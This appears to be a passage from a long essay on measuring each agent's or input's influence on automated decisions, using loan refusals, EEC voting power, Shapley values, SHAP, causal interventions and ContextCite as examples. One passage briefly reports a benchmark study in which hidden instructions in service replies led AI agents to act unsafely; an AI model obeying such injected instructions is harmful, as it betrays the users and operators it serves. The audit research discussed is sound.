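| Existing debt | 30 | 42 | 12 | 34 | 4 |
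| Income | 35 | 45 | 10 | 38 | 3 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 24 | 9 | 24 | 9 |
| Total | 130 | 183 | 53 | 152 | 22 |

The lender sorts the factors by shortfall and gives those with the largest shortfalls as its reasons. If it gives two, comparing the applicant with all applicants produces "payment history" and "existing debt", while comparing the applicant with those who just pass produces "time in current job" and "payment history". Time in the job moves from last place to first because people who just pass have payment histories almost as poor as this applicant's, but have been in their jobs as long as everybody else.

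Both letters would be accurate, but to write either one the lender must first rank the factors by how far each pulled the score below a reference. That ranking measures influence, even though the letter leaves out the numbers. The lender could avoid choosing among four factors by listing them all, but it couldn't reasonably list twelve, since the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of *either* approved method, which is a loose test when the approved methods disagree this much.

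The letters also don't tell the applicant what would have been enough to get the loan. An average payment history would have added 22 points and secured it. Having the same time in the job, payment history and debt as people who just pass would have brought the total to only 149. The kind of letter the CJEU suggested would be more useful, but the lender would have to calculate how different data would have changed the result.

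*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) argues that both kinds of explanation are useful only if changing a factor corresponds to something a person can do, and if the model stays the same in the meantime. An applicant who spends another year in the same job may find that the lender has since changed its scorecard. The paper also objects that such explanations give decision makers "unchecked power". In the example, the lender can choose which average to use, and so decide whether the applicant hears about their debt.

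### When the stated reasons leave out what mattered

The main objection to relying on reasons is that an accurate reason can still hide the cause. Suppose the bank that misread the payslip tells the applicant it refused them mainly because of their credit history. This is true in the sense that A's mark was the furthest below average. But A may have given a low mark because C sent it the wrong income. The applicant checks their credit file, finds no mistakes, and gives up. If the bank had measured the effect of the income figure on A's mark, it could have told the applicant about that effect.

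Cobbe and colleagues reply persuasively that people can inspect and challenge the process as well as the letter. An investigator who follows the log back from A's mark will find C's mistake. By the standards of administrative law, relying on a wrong fact is a fault in itself, however many points it took away. The bank can then decide again with the right figure, and nobody needs to work out how much the wrong one mattered.

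This is enough if the applicant wants a fresh decision, but not if they lost a house because of the delay and want compensation, since the bank might have refused them anyway.

The reply is also weaker for language models. Determining whether an official took something irrelevant into account is manageable when the official had a short file. But a model may receive 40 messages at once, some of which will almost certainly be irrelevant. If receiving a message counts as considering it, nearly every decision breaks the rule. If it doesn't, the investigator needs evidence that the message affected the output, and so has to measure influence after all.

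The organisation may also describe one process and use another. CK's case raised this concern because the favourable score she received didn't match the refusal. The CJEU held that, if a different profile had led to the refusal, the company had to explain how it had produced that profile.

Kroll and colleagues propose technical checks for this problem, including cryptographic commitments. The bank combines its scoring rule with a long random number and publishes a hash of the result before it considers any applications. In a dispute, it shows the rule and the number to a court, which can recompute the hash and confirm that the bank hasn't changed the rule. With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank could show, without revealing the rule, that the committed rule produced a particular result.

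These tools suit a fixed formula like the one that combines the three marks. The bank could also commit to the model and prompt behind agent A. But A may give different marks for identical input, so proof that the bank ran the right model wouldn't prove that it held every applicant to the same standard.

### When every agent has a reason but the group doesn't

Reasons are easiest to assign when agents work in stages. The CFPB's commentary covers systems that combine a credit score with a person's judgement. If the applicant fails the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If they pass but a person refuses them, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed, even if the score used the same factors. If the score falls between a pass and a fail and a person refuses them, the reasons must come from both the score and the person's review. A bank could apply the same approach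 to agents by treating each one as a stage.

Reasons are harder to record when agents decide together. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a study of programs that sort cases into categories, distinguishes necessary reasons from sufficient ones. Necessary reasons are short and informative, but a decision may have none. It always has at least one sufficient reason, and it can have many. Suppose the bank refuses a loan whenever at least two of its three agents object, and all three do. Any two objections were sufficient, so there are three sufficient pairs and no single objection was necessary. If nine agents all object and the bank needs five objections to refuse, there are 126 sufficient groups of five.

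A group's decision can even contradict the group's reasons. Suppose A, B and C each review the whole application, and the bank follows their majority vote. The bank's policy is to lend only if the income is high enough and the payslip is genuine.

| | Is the income high enough? | Is the payslip genuine? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Refuse |
| B | Yes | No | Refuse |
| C | Yes | Yes | Lend |
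| Majority | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

A and B each have a sound reason for their vote, given what they found. But the bank can't honestly write that the income was too low or that the payslip was forged, because two of its three agents disagreed with each claim. If the bank had instead taken a majority vote on each question and then applied its policy, it would have approved the loan. Legal theorists call this conflict the doctrinal paradox.

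Percentages for A and B wouldn't resolve the contradiction. The reviewable record that Cobbe and colleagues ask for would at least expose it, because the record would cover each model and how the models interact in practice. It would contain each agent's findings, the voting rule, and the name of whoever chose to have the agents vote. The applicant could then challenge that choice. They would have much less to challenge if the agents had exchanged messages until they agreed, since nobody at the bank would have chosen a rule for combining the agents' views.

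## The case for dividing the outcome into shares

An applicant can contest the reason for a refusal, but the bank can't use it to judge whether its fraud check matters more than its credit check, or whether either is worth its cost. The bank needs comparable numbers for that, and one way to get them is to treat the refusal as a total of 1 and divide it among the agents.

The best-known way to do this comes from research on voting, where a member's number of votes can be a poor measure of its influence. The standard example is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes.

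Luxembourg held about 6% of the votes, but its vote could never change the outcome. *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) explains that all the other members had even numbers of votes. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass. If the other members cast 12 or more yes votes, it passed without Luxembourg. Otherwise they cast at most 10, and Luxembourg could only raise the total to 11.

*Switching-Algebraic Calculation of Banzhaf Voting Indices* (2023) gives the same rule without vote weights. A proposal passes if France, Germany and Italy all agree, or if two of them agree with both Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg doesn't appear in this version. Its weight could have been anything from 0 to just under 2 without changing any result, much as several sets of weights fit the bank's rule about objections.

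### Counting the votes that decide

The two standard measures of voting power both count how often a member's vote decides the result.

The Banzhaf index covers every way the other members could vote. In the Council, the other five had 2⁵, or 32, combinations of yes and no. France's vote was decisive in 10 of them, Belgium's in 6 and Luxembourg's in none, according to Kirsch and Langner (2008), in *Power indices and minimal winning coalitions*. If all the combinations were equally likely, France had a 10 in 32 chance of being decisive. Dividing each country's count by 42, the total for all six countries, gives its share.

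In the Shapley–Shubik index, the members join the yes side one at a time in a random order, and the member whose votes bring the total to at least 12 gets all the credit. France is that member in 168 of the 720 possible orders, and Belgium in 108. *Brexit* (Petróczy, Rogers and Kóczy, 2018) gives both indices along with what each country paid into the EEC budget.

| | Votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf share | Shapley–Shubik share | Share of budget paid |
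|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.3% | 28% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 14.3% | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

Belgium had half as many votes as France but nearly two thirds of its power. The gap between votes and power would have been wider if France had left and the threshold had dropped to 9. Petróczy and colleagues calculate that Luxembourg and Belgium would then each have had 13.3% of the power, although Belgium had twice as many votes as Luxembourg. After Greece joined, Luxembourg did have the same voting power as Denmark and Ireland with one vote fewer than either, according to *Voting in the European Union*.

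Petróczy and colleagues and *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) both match the indices to different meanings of power. The Banzhaf index fits power as influence, the chance of changing whether a proposal passes. The Shapley–Shubik index fits power as the share a member can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide. A refused loan isn't obviously a prize, so a bank that divides it into shares needs a reason to treat it as one.

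### Why the division has only one answer

Both indices use a *value function*, written v(S), which gives what the members of each coalition S could achieve without the others. In the Council, v(S) is 1 if the countries in S can pass a proposal and 0 if they can't. For the loan, v(S) is 1 if the objections of the agents in S are enough for a refusal. Other values are possible, such as a credit score or a grade for a team's work.

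*The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, shows that a group can't always give each agent the amount it adds when it joins all the others. If the group can produce nothing unless everyone takes part, each member adds the whole value, and the group can't give the whole value to every member.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley instead averaged what a member adds over all orders of joining. With n members, the share of member i is

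φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every coalition S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since those before i can arrive in |S|! orders and those after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The Shapley–Shubik index is this formula applied to a vote.

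Averaging over orders may look arbitrary, but it is the only method that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: an agent that never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

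(Shapley's 1953 paper had three axioms, as Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, lists them, because the first combined efficiency with the dummy condition.)

The loan rule is small enough to show why only one answer is left. The bank refuses if A objects and at least one of B and C objects. Its value function is

v = [A and B] + [A and C] − [A and B and C]

where each bracket counts as 1 if all the agents in it object and 0 otherwise. If all three object, this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

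In the bracket [A and B], C is a dummy and gets zero. A and B are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and the shares must add up to 1, so they get ½ each. In the same way, [A and C] gives ½ each to A and C, and [A and B and C] gives ⅓ to everyone. By linearity, the shares for the whole rule are

A: ½ + ½ − ⅓ = 2/3
B: ½ + 0 − ⅓ = 1/6
C: 0 + ½ − ⅓ = 1/6

No step left any choice. Every value function splits into all-or-nothing parts like these in exactly one way, so the argument works for any number of agents and any rule.

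Linearity is the hardest of the four to accept, because the bank never ran three separate rules and added them together. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it is enough to apply the axioms to the rule under study, the versions of it that involve only some of the agents, and sums and differences of those. An auditor who accepts the axioms for those rules gets the same shares without having to accept them for unrelated decisions.

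### The shares for the loan refusal

Listing the orders in which the objections can be added, one at a time, gives the same answer. The last column shows whose objection turns an approval into a refusal.

| Order | Objection that completes the refusal |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the refusal in four orders out of six, B in one and C in one.

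To calculate each agent's Banzhaf value, the auditor looks at the four combinations of objections the other two agents could make. A decides the outcome in the three where B or C objects. B decides it only in the one where A objects and C doesn't, and C only in the one where A objects and B doesn't. The values are therefore 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. They add up to 1.25, so anyone who wants shares has to scale them to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Scaling loses information, because the 3/4 is A's chance of being decisive if the others' objections are coin tosses, whereas the 0.6 only means that A has three of the five deciding positions.

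The Banzhaf and Shapley values are closely related. Suppose every agent objects with the same probability p, independently of the others. A then decides the outcome with probability 2p − p², and B with probability p − p². At p = ½ these are 3/4 and 1/4, the Banzhaf values. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, these probabilities average 2/3 and 1/6, the Shapley values.

This fits the advice of Kirsch and Langner, who recommend the Banzhaf index when voters act independently and the Shapley–Shubik index when a common belief affects them all. Agents that run on the same language model may well share a tendency to be strict or lenient, which is an argument for Shapley–Shubik. But a bank can look up how often its agents object instead of guessing p. If each objects to one application in ten, A is decisive 19% of the time and B 9%. A then matters about twice as much as B, rather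 than four times as much, as the Shapley–Shubik shares of 2/3 and 1/6 would suggest.

Those figures describe the rule before anyone has seen an application. They match the shares for our applicant only because all three agents objected. If only A and B object to an applicant, C's share is 0 and A and B get ½ each. A's share drops from 2/3 to ½, even though A did the same thing under the same rule.

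### From voters to the inputs of a model

Researchers then replaced the voters with the inputs of a machine-learning model, such as income, debts and time in the current job. The total to divide is the model's output for one applicant, measured from some starting point, and v(S) is the output when the model has only the inputs in S. But most models can't run with inputs missing, so the missing inputs need substitute values.

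Quantitative Input Influence, which Datta, Sen and Zick published in 2016, fills each gap with a random value of that input from the data. It draws the values separately, so a stand-in income takes no account of the applicant's job. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses an average over people who share the known inputs:

v(S) = E[ f(x′) | x′ matches the applicant on the inputs in S ]

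Here f is the model, x′ is a person drawn from the data, and E means the average. If the only known input is that the applicant earns €2,300, v(S) is the model's average output for people who earn €2,300. Most programs that compute SHAP values approximate this average. A simpler option is to give every missing input a fixed baseline value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this Baseline Shapley. For a weighted sum like the bank's score, using the reference marks as the baseline gives exactly the contributions calculated earlier.

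Integrated gradients, another method from 2017, doesn't switch inputs on one at a time. It moves all of them together from the baseline x′ to the applicant's real values x, and adds up how much each one changes the output on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real values. The expression in brackets is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to input i at that point on the path. The formula comes from *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968), which extended the Shapley value to games with so many players that no single one has any weight. Each input is like a crowd of tiny players, and at any point on the path the same fraction of every crowd has joined. The average over p in the loan example was an integral of this kind.

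Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley have a common origin but can disagree. Suppose a model computes risk as d² × r, where d is the applicant's debt and r is the interest rate, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Both inputs are 1 for the applicant and 0 for the baseline, so both methods divide a risk of 1. Neither input raises the risk while the other is at zero, so Baseline Shapley gives them ½ each. Integrated gradients gives debt the integral of 2α² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3, and gives the interest rate the integral of α² over the same range, which is 1/3.

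Integrated gradients also requires a model whose output has a gradient. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this excludes models made of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. It also excludes a simple yes-or-no rule, such as a pass mark.

### From inputs to agents

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, the problem of dividing an outcome is called credit assignment. A team of agents gets one reward, and the training method has to determine whose behaviour to encourage. Value Decomposition Networks, a method from 2018, learns to express the team's expected reward as a sum with one term for each agent. QMIX, from the same year, allows more complicated combinations. Other researchers have used Shapley values for the same purpose.

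*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods don't transfer easily to language models. Most of the methods assume a small set of actions that agents repeat many times, with frequent numerical rewards. Language-model agents rarely write the same message twice and often get a single grade at the end.

Yang and colleagues propose using Shapley values to divide the grade among the agents. In their example, a team has a planner, an agent that queries a database, and an analyst that interprets the results. An evaluator scores the team's final answer from 0 to 1. To find v(S), the score when only the agents in S take part, they would replay the original run up to the first turn of an agent outside S. From then on, a stand-in would replace each agent outside S, and the agents in S would write new messages. The stand-in could do nothing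 or be a fixed reference model.

Here is how the calculation might go for a run that scored 0.85. (All the scores for incomplete teams are invented.)

| Agents present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Planner only | 0 |
| Analyst only | 0 |
| Database only | 0.10 |
| Planner and analyst | 0 |
| Planner and database | 0.30 |
| Database and analyst | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.85 |

The planner adds nothing on its own or when it joins the analyst, 0.20 when it joins the database agent, and 0.35 when it joins both. It comes first in a third of the orders, after only the analyst in a sixth, after only the database agent in a sixth, and last in a third. Its share is therefore 0.20/6 + 0.35/3 = 0.15. The same calculation gives 0.45 to the database agent and 0.25 to the analyst, and the three shares add up to 0.85. An agent that makes the team worse can get a negative share. The table doubles with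 every extra agent, so a team of ten would need 1,024 scores.

The framework then divides each agent's share among its messages. A judge, which may be a language model, labels each message by whether it pushes in the same direction as the agent's overall contribution, against it, or neither way. If the agent was harmful overall, the messages that contributed to the harm get the largest penalties.

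Yang and colleagues write that the shares add up to the team's score, but by the formula they add up to the team's score minus the score when stand-ins replace every agent. The two are equal if the stand-ins do nothing and so score zero. If the stand-ins are a capable reference model that would have scored 0.25 without the team, a team score of 0.85 leaves only 0.60 to divide.

The framework also uses shares only for successful runs. When a run fails, it looks for the first error and treats later attempts at repair as good behaviour. An auditor investigating a bad decision would therefore get no shares from the framework. The paper is theoretical and leaves testing to future work, so there is no evidence yet that training on these shares improves a team.

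SHARP (2026), which Yang and colleagues mention, also uses Shapley-based credit for teams of agents. *Explainable Decision Support in Multi-Agent AI Systems Using L-Valued Information Flow* (Jana, 2026) builds Shapley values into the way a system combines its agents' information, so that the system produces an explanation along with the decision. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider problem of identifying which agent caused a team's failure as a distinct and rapidly growing research area.

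### What a bank can do with shares that add up

These shares are practical because a bank can do ordinary accounting with them. Suppose the bank refused 1,000 loans last month under the rule about objections. All three agents objected in 600 of these cases, and only A and B objected in the other 400.

| | 600 refusals, all three objected | 400 refusals, only A and B objected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
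| A | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| B | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Sum | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The totals account for every refusal exactly once, whereas unscaled Banzhaf values would add up to 750 for the 600 refusals in the first column. The division is linear, so the bank gets the same totals whether it divides the refusals one by one, by branch or all together.

A manager can also compare the shares with other quantities that add up. C accounts for a tenth of the refusals, so if it uses half of the computing budget, the manager has a reason to look into it. In the EEC table, for example, Belgium had 15% of the power and paid 7.9% of the budget, while France had 23.3% and paid 28%. If the bank buys its agents from different suppliers, it could pay each supplier according to its agents' shares.

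But the shares don't measure what the bank would lose by switching an agent off. Without C, it would still have refused all 1,000 loans. Without B, it would have granted 400 of them, although B's share is only 300. To decide whether to keep an agent, the bank needs those figures and can ignore the shares.

Payment by share also creates odd incentives. Yang and colleagues write that an agent that duplicates another's work gets almost no credit. That would be true if the duplicate always came second, but Shapley values average over all the orders. If either of two agents could do the whole job alone, each comes first half of the time, and symmetry requires them to get half each. A supplier could take advantage of this by adding a copy of its own agent. There would then be three interchangeable agents with a third each, and the supplier's total would rise from a half to two thirds, for no extra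 work. (Copying can also backfire. Under the loan rule, B would get ½ if C didn't exist, but B and C together get only ⅓.)

### What the axioms leave open

If two auditors agree on the agents and the value function, only one way of dividing the outcome satisfies all the axioms. Banzhaf values don't, because they violate efficiency when unscaled. Scaling them violates linearity, since the divisor changes with the value function.

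The axioms don't help the auditors agree on the value function, however, and the shares can depend heavily on it. For example, as *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out, a total of 12 votes was enough only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. For other decisions by weighted voting, at least four of the six countries also had to agree. Under that rule, Luxembourg could decide the result when France, Germany and Italy voted yes and Belgium and the Netherlands voted no. This happens in 12 of the 720 orders, which gives Luxembourg a share of 1.7%.

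The paper also considers what would happen if Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which have close ties, settled their position by a majority among themselves and then cast their five votes together. Under the plain 12-vote rule, Luxembourg's share would rise from 0 to 10%, Belgium's and the Netherlands' would each drop from 15% to 10%, and the large countries' shares wouldn't change. These figures leave out persuasion. When France boycotted the Council in 1965, for example, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, kept the members talking and proposed a compromise, neither of which depended on his country's voting power.

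The bank has the same problem when its agents talk to one another. Suppose A objected because C had sent it the wrong income. To calculate v(S) for a coalition without C, the auditor has to decide what A would have done. The auditor can keep A's objection as the log records it, which gives the same shares as before, 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, or assume that A wouldn't have objected without C's message. Under the second assumption, the bank refuses only if both A and C are present, so they get ½ each and B gets nothing. This triples C's share, yet both divisions satisfy all four axioms.

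For model inputs, Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the choice of value function matters so much that it leaves "the uniqueness result meaningless". In one of their examples, a model takes inputs x and y and outputs y². Almost everyone in the data has x = 1 and y = 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. One person has x = 5 and y = 5, which gives an output of 25 and leaves 22.5 to divide between the inputs. Nobody else has x = 5, so anyone who learns this person's x also knows their y. SHAP averages the output over people who match on the known inputs, so it gives x and y 11.25 each, even though the model ignores x.

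Formally, the dummy axiom still holds here, because it applies to the value function, where x does add something, and not to the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem with real data when they trained a model to predict the progress of diabetes from records of 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but the other seven also got non-zero shares. With a tiny amount of noise in the data, no two patients had exactly the same values, and all ten inputs got identical shares. Baseline Shapley gave the seven unused inputs shares of zero.

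I think it goes too far to call the result "meaningless" if the auditor's question is clear enough to determine a value function. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses gender should want a method that gives unused inputs zero. An auditor who wants to know whether the model's outputs track gender through another input, such as working hours, may prefer a method that gives gender some credit. The axioms don't determine which of these questions to ask, and an auditor who reports only that the shares are "Shapley values" hasn't said which one was investigated.

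Sundararajan and Najmi respond by applying the axioms to the model itself and adding others, such as the requirement that the shares not depend on whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. They prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all of these axioms. But the method takes the baseline as given, so the lender would still have to choose between the average applicant and one who barely passes.

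## The case for rerunning the decision with one part changed

An applicant who thinks they were refused a loan because of a misread payslip needs to know whether the bank would have lent the money if C had read the payslip correctly. They don't need to know any agent's share of the refusal. On the view that starts from the applicant's question, influence is whatever changes when somebody changes one part of a decision, so an auditor has to measure it by making the change and seeing what happens.

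Patterns in old records can't replace rerunning the decision with one part changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined 9,199 runs from a safety benchmark in which hidden instructions had led an AI agent to act unsafely. In 84.9% of these runs, the instructions had arrived in a reply from an outside service, but that figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design, since 84.6% of the tasks the researchers could classify delivered the instructions that way. After adjusting for the type of attack, Pakhomov and Nijkamp couldn't tell whether replies from services were any more dangerous than local files.

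They argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something earlier in the run should restore the run to a saved point, change only that part of what the agent sees, and let the agent continue.

### Setting a value instead of looking it up

A *structural causal model* describes a decision as a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from others. For the bank's weighted score, the model might be

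income figure = C's reading of the payslip
A's mark = A's response to the income figure and the credit history
score = 0.5A + 0.3B + 0.2C
decision = refuse if the score is below 60

An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Researchers write it with the *do-operation*, so do(income figure = €3,200) replaces the first line with €3,200. A's mark and the score may then change, but the payslip and the credit history can't, because neither depends on the income figure.

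Searching the log for applicants whose income figure was €3,200 and averaging A's marks for them could give a different result. Those applicants may also have better credit histories, which would raise their marks regardless of how A treated their incomes. SHAP's average over people with matching inputs has the same weakness, which is why an input that the model ignored could receive half the credit.

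Nobody can write out the equation for A's mark, and the mark varies between runs, so the auditor has to run A several times. Suppose they run it 20 times with an income of €3,200, and in 15 of those runs A gives a mark of at least 56, enough to secure the loan. They should also run A 20 times with the original €2,300. If A gives at least 56 in two of those runs, correcting the income raised the chance of a loan from 10% to 75%. Without the runs on the original income, the auditor would credit the correction with some loans that A would have allowed anyway.

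An auditor can easily change two things at once by accident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the same text as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from one of these other sources. An auditor who types the correct income into A's instructions instead of C's message might therefore be measuring the effect of the new source as well as the new figure.

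### Removing one objection

The simplest intervention takes away one contributor and keeps the rest:

leave-one-out effect = outcome with everyone − outcome with everyone except one

If a refusal counts as 1 and a loan as 0, A's objection has an effect of 1 and B's and C's each have an effect of 0, because a refusal requires A's objection and only one of the other two.

The effects add up to 1 only by coincidence. If the bank refused only when all three agents objected, each would have an effect of 1 and the total would be 3. If any single objection were enough, each effect would be 0. Shares would have to add up to 1, but a leave-one-out effect only describes what would have happened without one agent. A manager may mistakenly read the zeros for B and C as permission to drop both. With both removed, the bank would have granted this loan.

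Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a similar problem in elections. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote changed the result, so the leave-one-out test finds that nobody caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern instead ask how many other things would have to be different before one person's vote became decisive. They call such a set of changes a contingency. If the smallest one that works contains k changes, the voter's *degree of responsibility* is

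1 / (k + 1)

After an 11–0 win, five voters would have to switch to make the result 6–5, at which point each remaining winning vote is decisive. Each of the 11 voters therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each winning voter has a degree of 1.

Removing A's objection alone would have secured the loan, so k is 0 and A's degree is 1. For B, the auditor first supposes that C hadn't objected. The bank still refuses because A and B object, but it would grant the loan if B's objection were removed too. B's objection becomes decisive after one other change, so k is 1 and B's degree is 1/2. The same reasoning gives C a degree of 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the same two values, 1 and 1/2, for two voters in a weighted vote.

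These numbers are more informative than 1, 0 and 0, and according to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) they qualitatively match how people allocate responsibility. But they are coarse, because the definition depends only on the number of changes and not on how likely they are. B gets 1/2 whether C objects to nearly every application or hardly any.

The degrees also depend on how much detail the auditor puts in the model. Suppose the bank's software stops reading objections once a refusal is certain, and B's arrives before C's. If the model includes this, C's objection isn't a cause and its degree drops to 0. B's degree is 1 if the auditor may hold fixed the fact that the software didn't read C's objection, even while imagining that B never objected, and 1/2 if the auditor rules that out because the software would then have read C's. Chockler and Halpern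 find the same ambiguity when two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first.

"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" separates responsibility from *blame*, which takes into account what an agent could have known beforehand. If one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet and none of them knows who has it, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. Each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10 if he considers all ten equally likely to have the bullet.

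Suppose B has to answer first in the loan decision, and past records suggest that A and C each object half of the time, independently. B's responsibility for a refusal is 1 if only A joins it, 1/2 if both do, and 0 if A doesn't object. Its degree of blame is the average, 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0, or 3/8. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what somebody should have known, as with a doctor who never checked a drug's side effects. They deliberately leave intentions and the other options a person had out of their definitions, so the definitions don't settle who is morally at fault.

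### When a person revises an estimate after advice

An auditor can't delete an adviser from a loan officer's memory, so psychologists usually compare the officer's estimates before and after the advice. The standard measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If the officer first puts the chance of repayment at 60%, an agent advises 80%, and the officer settles on 70%, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5, because the officer has moved halfway to the advice.

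People usually move less than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice.

The formula breaks down in several ordinary situations, as the invented cases below show.

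| Initial estimate | Advice | Final estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 70 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 80 | 85 | 1.25 |
| 60 | 80 | 50 | −0.5 |
| 60 | 61 | 65 | 5 |
| 60 | 60 | 65 | Undefined |

Researchers handle these cases in different ways. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* sets every value above 1 to 1. It also ignores minus signs, so an officer who reacts against the advice and moves from 60 to 50 gets the same 0.5 as one who moves toward it, to 70. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* drops cases where the final estimate lies outside the range between the initial estimate and the advice, and those where the advice matched the initial estimate. A study of dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, keeps the minus signs but cuts the values off at −1 and 1. Two banks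 with identical records could get different average weights if they chose different methods.

With two advisers, one case isn't enough to find the weights. Suppose the officer starts at 60, receives advice of 80 and 50, and ends at 65. Weights of 0.25 and 0 fit this result, but so do 0.5 and 0.5. The first pair means the officer ignored the second adviser and mostly kept the initial estimate, while the second means the officer abandoned the initial estimate.

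In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) fit one set of weights to many rounds of a forecasting game with 69 participants. When participants saw advice from both a company's AI and a personal AI, they gave some weight to each and about a third of the total weight to their initial estimate.

If the officer only approves or refuses, there is no distance to measure. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs, instead measures how often people switched from their initial answer to the AI's. It also records how often they switched to a correct answer, and how often they kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

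None of these measures involves an intervention, so a person who appears to follow advice might have changed their mind after a second look without it. Testing for this requires a comparison group that gets no advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another person, or with nobody, and analysed data from 572 participants. Neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money.

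### Removing sources at random

Language models can be rerun with no memory of earlier runs, so an auditor can test them more directly. Suppose C read 98 sentences before writing "monthly income €2,300". A leave-one-out test would need 98 reruns, each omitting one sentence, and could still miss the cause. If both the payslip and a bank statement seemed to show €2,300, removing only one of them would not change what C wrote.

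Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random subsets instead. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of the sentences, with each equally likely to stay or go, and delete the rest.
2. Calculate the probability p that the model would write its original answer from what is left.
3. Convert p to ln(p / (1 − p)), known as the logit, which can take any value and so suits a linear formula better than a probability does.
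4. Repeat with other subsets, then fit logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … , where each v is 1 if its sentence stayed and 0 if it went.

The coefficients w are the influence weights. A weight of 2.2, for example, means that including the sentence could raise the probability of the original answer from 50% to 90%. The method only computes how likely the model was to write the original answer, so the model never has to write a new one. This requires access to the model's probabilities.

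Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a few sentences usually account for most of an answer. They therefore fit the formula with LASSO, a technique that shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. In their example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 subsets were enough to fit weights for 98 sentences. Two sentences had most of the influence, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

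An auditor can check the weights by adding them up for a new subset and comparing the total with what the model does with that subset. This comparison matters because the method is meant to find what led to an answer, whether or not it supports the answer. If C misread a blurred "€3,200" as "€2,300", a search of the documents for evidence supporting its figure would find none, but removing parts of the documents at random could still lead the auditor to the line that C misread.

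A linear formula can't represent every decision, however. Under the loan rule, an ordinary linear fit to all eight combinations of objections, without the logit or LASSO, gives A a weight of 3/4 and B and C 1/4 each, the same as their Banzhaf values. But when A alone objects, the formula predicts 1/2, halfway between lending and refusing, although the bank would lend.

### Redrawing one step of a run

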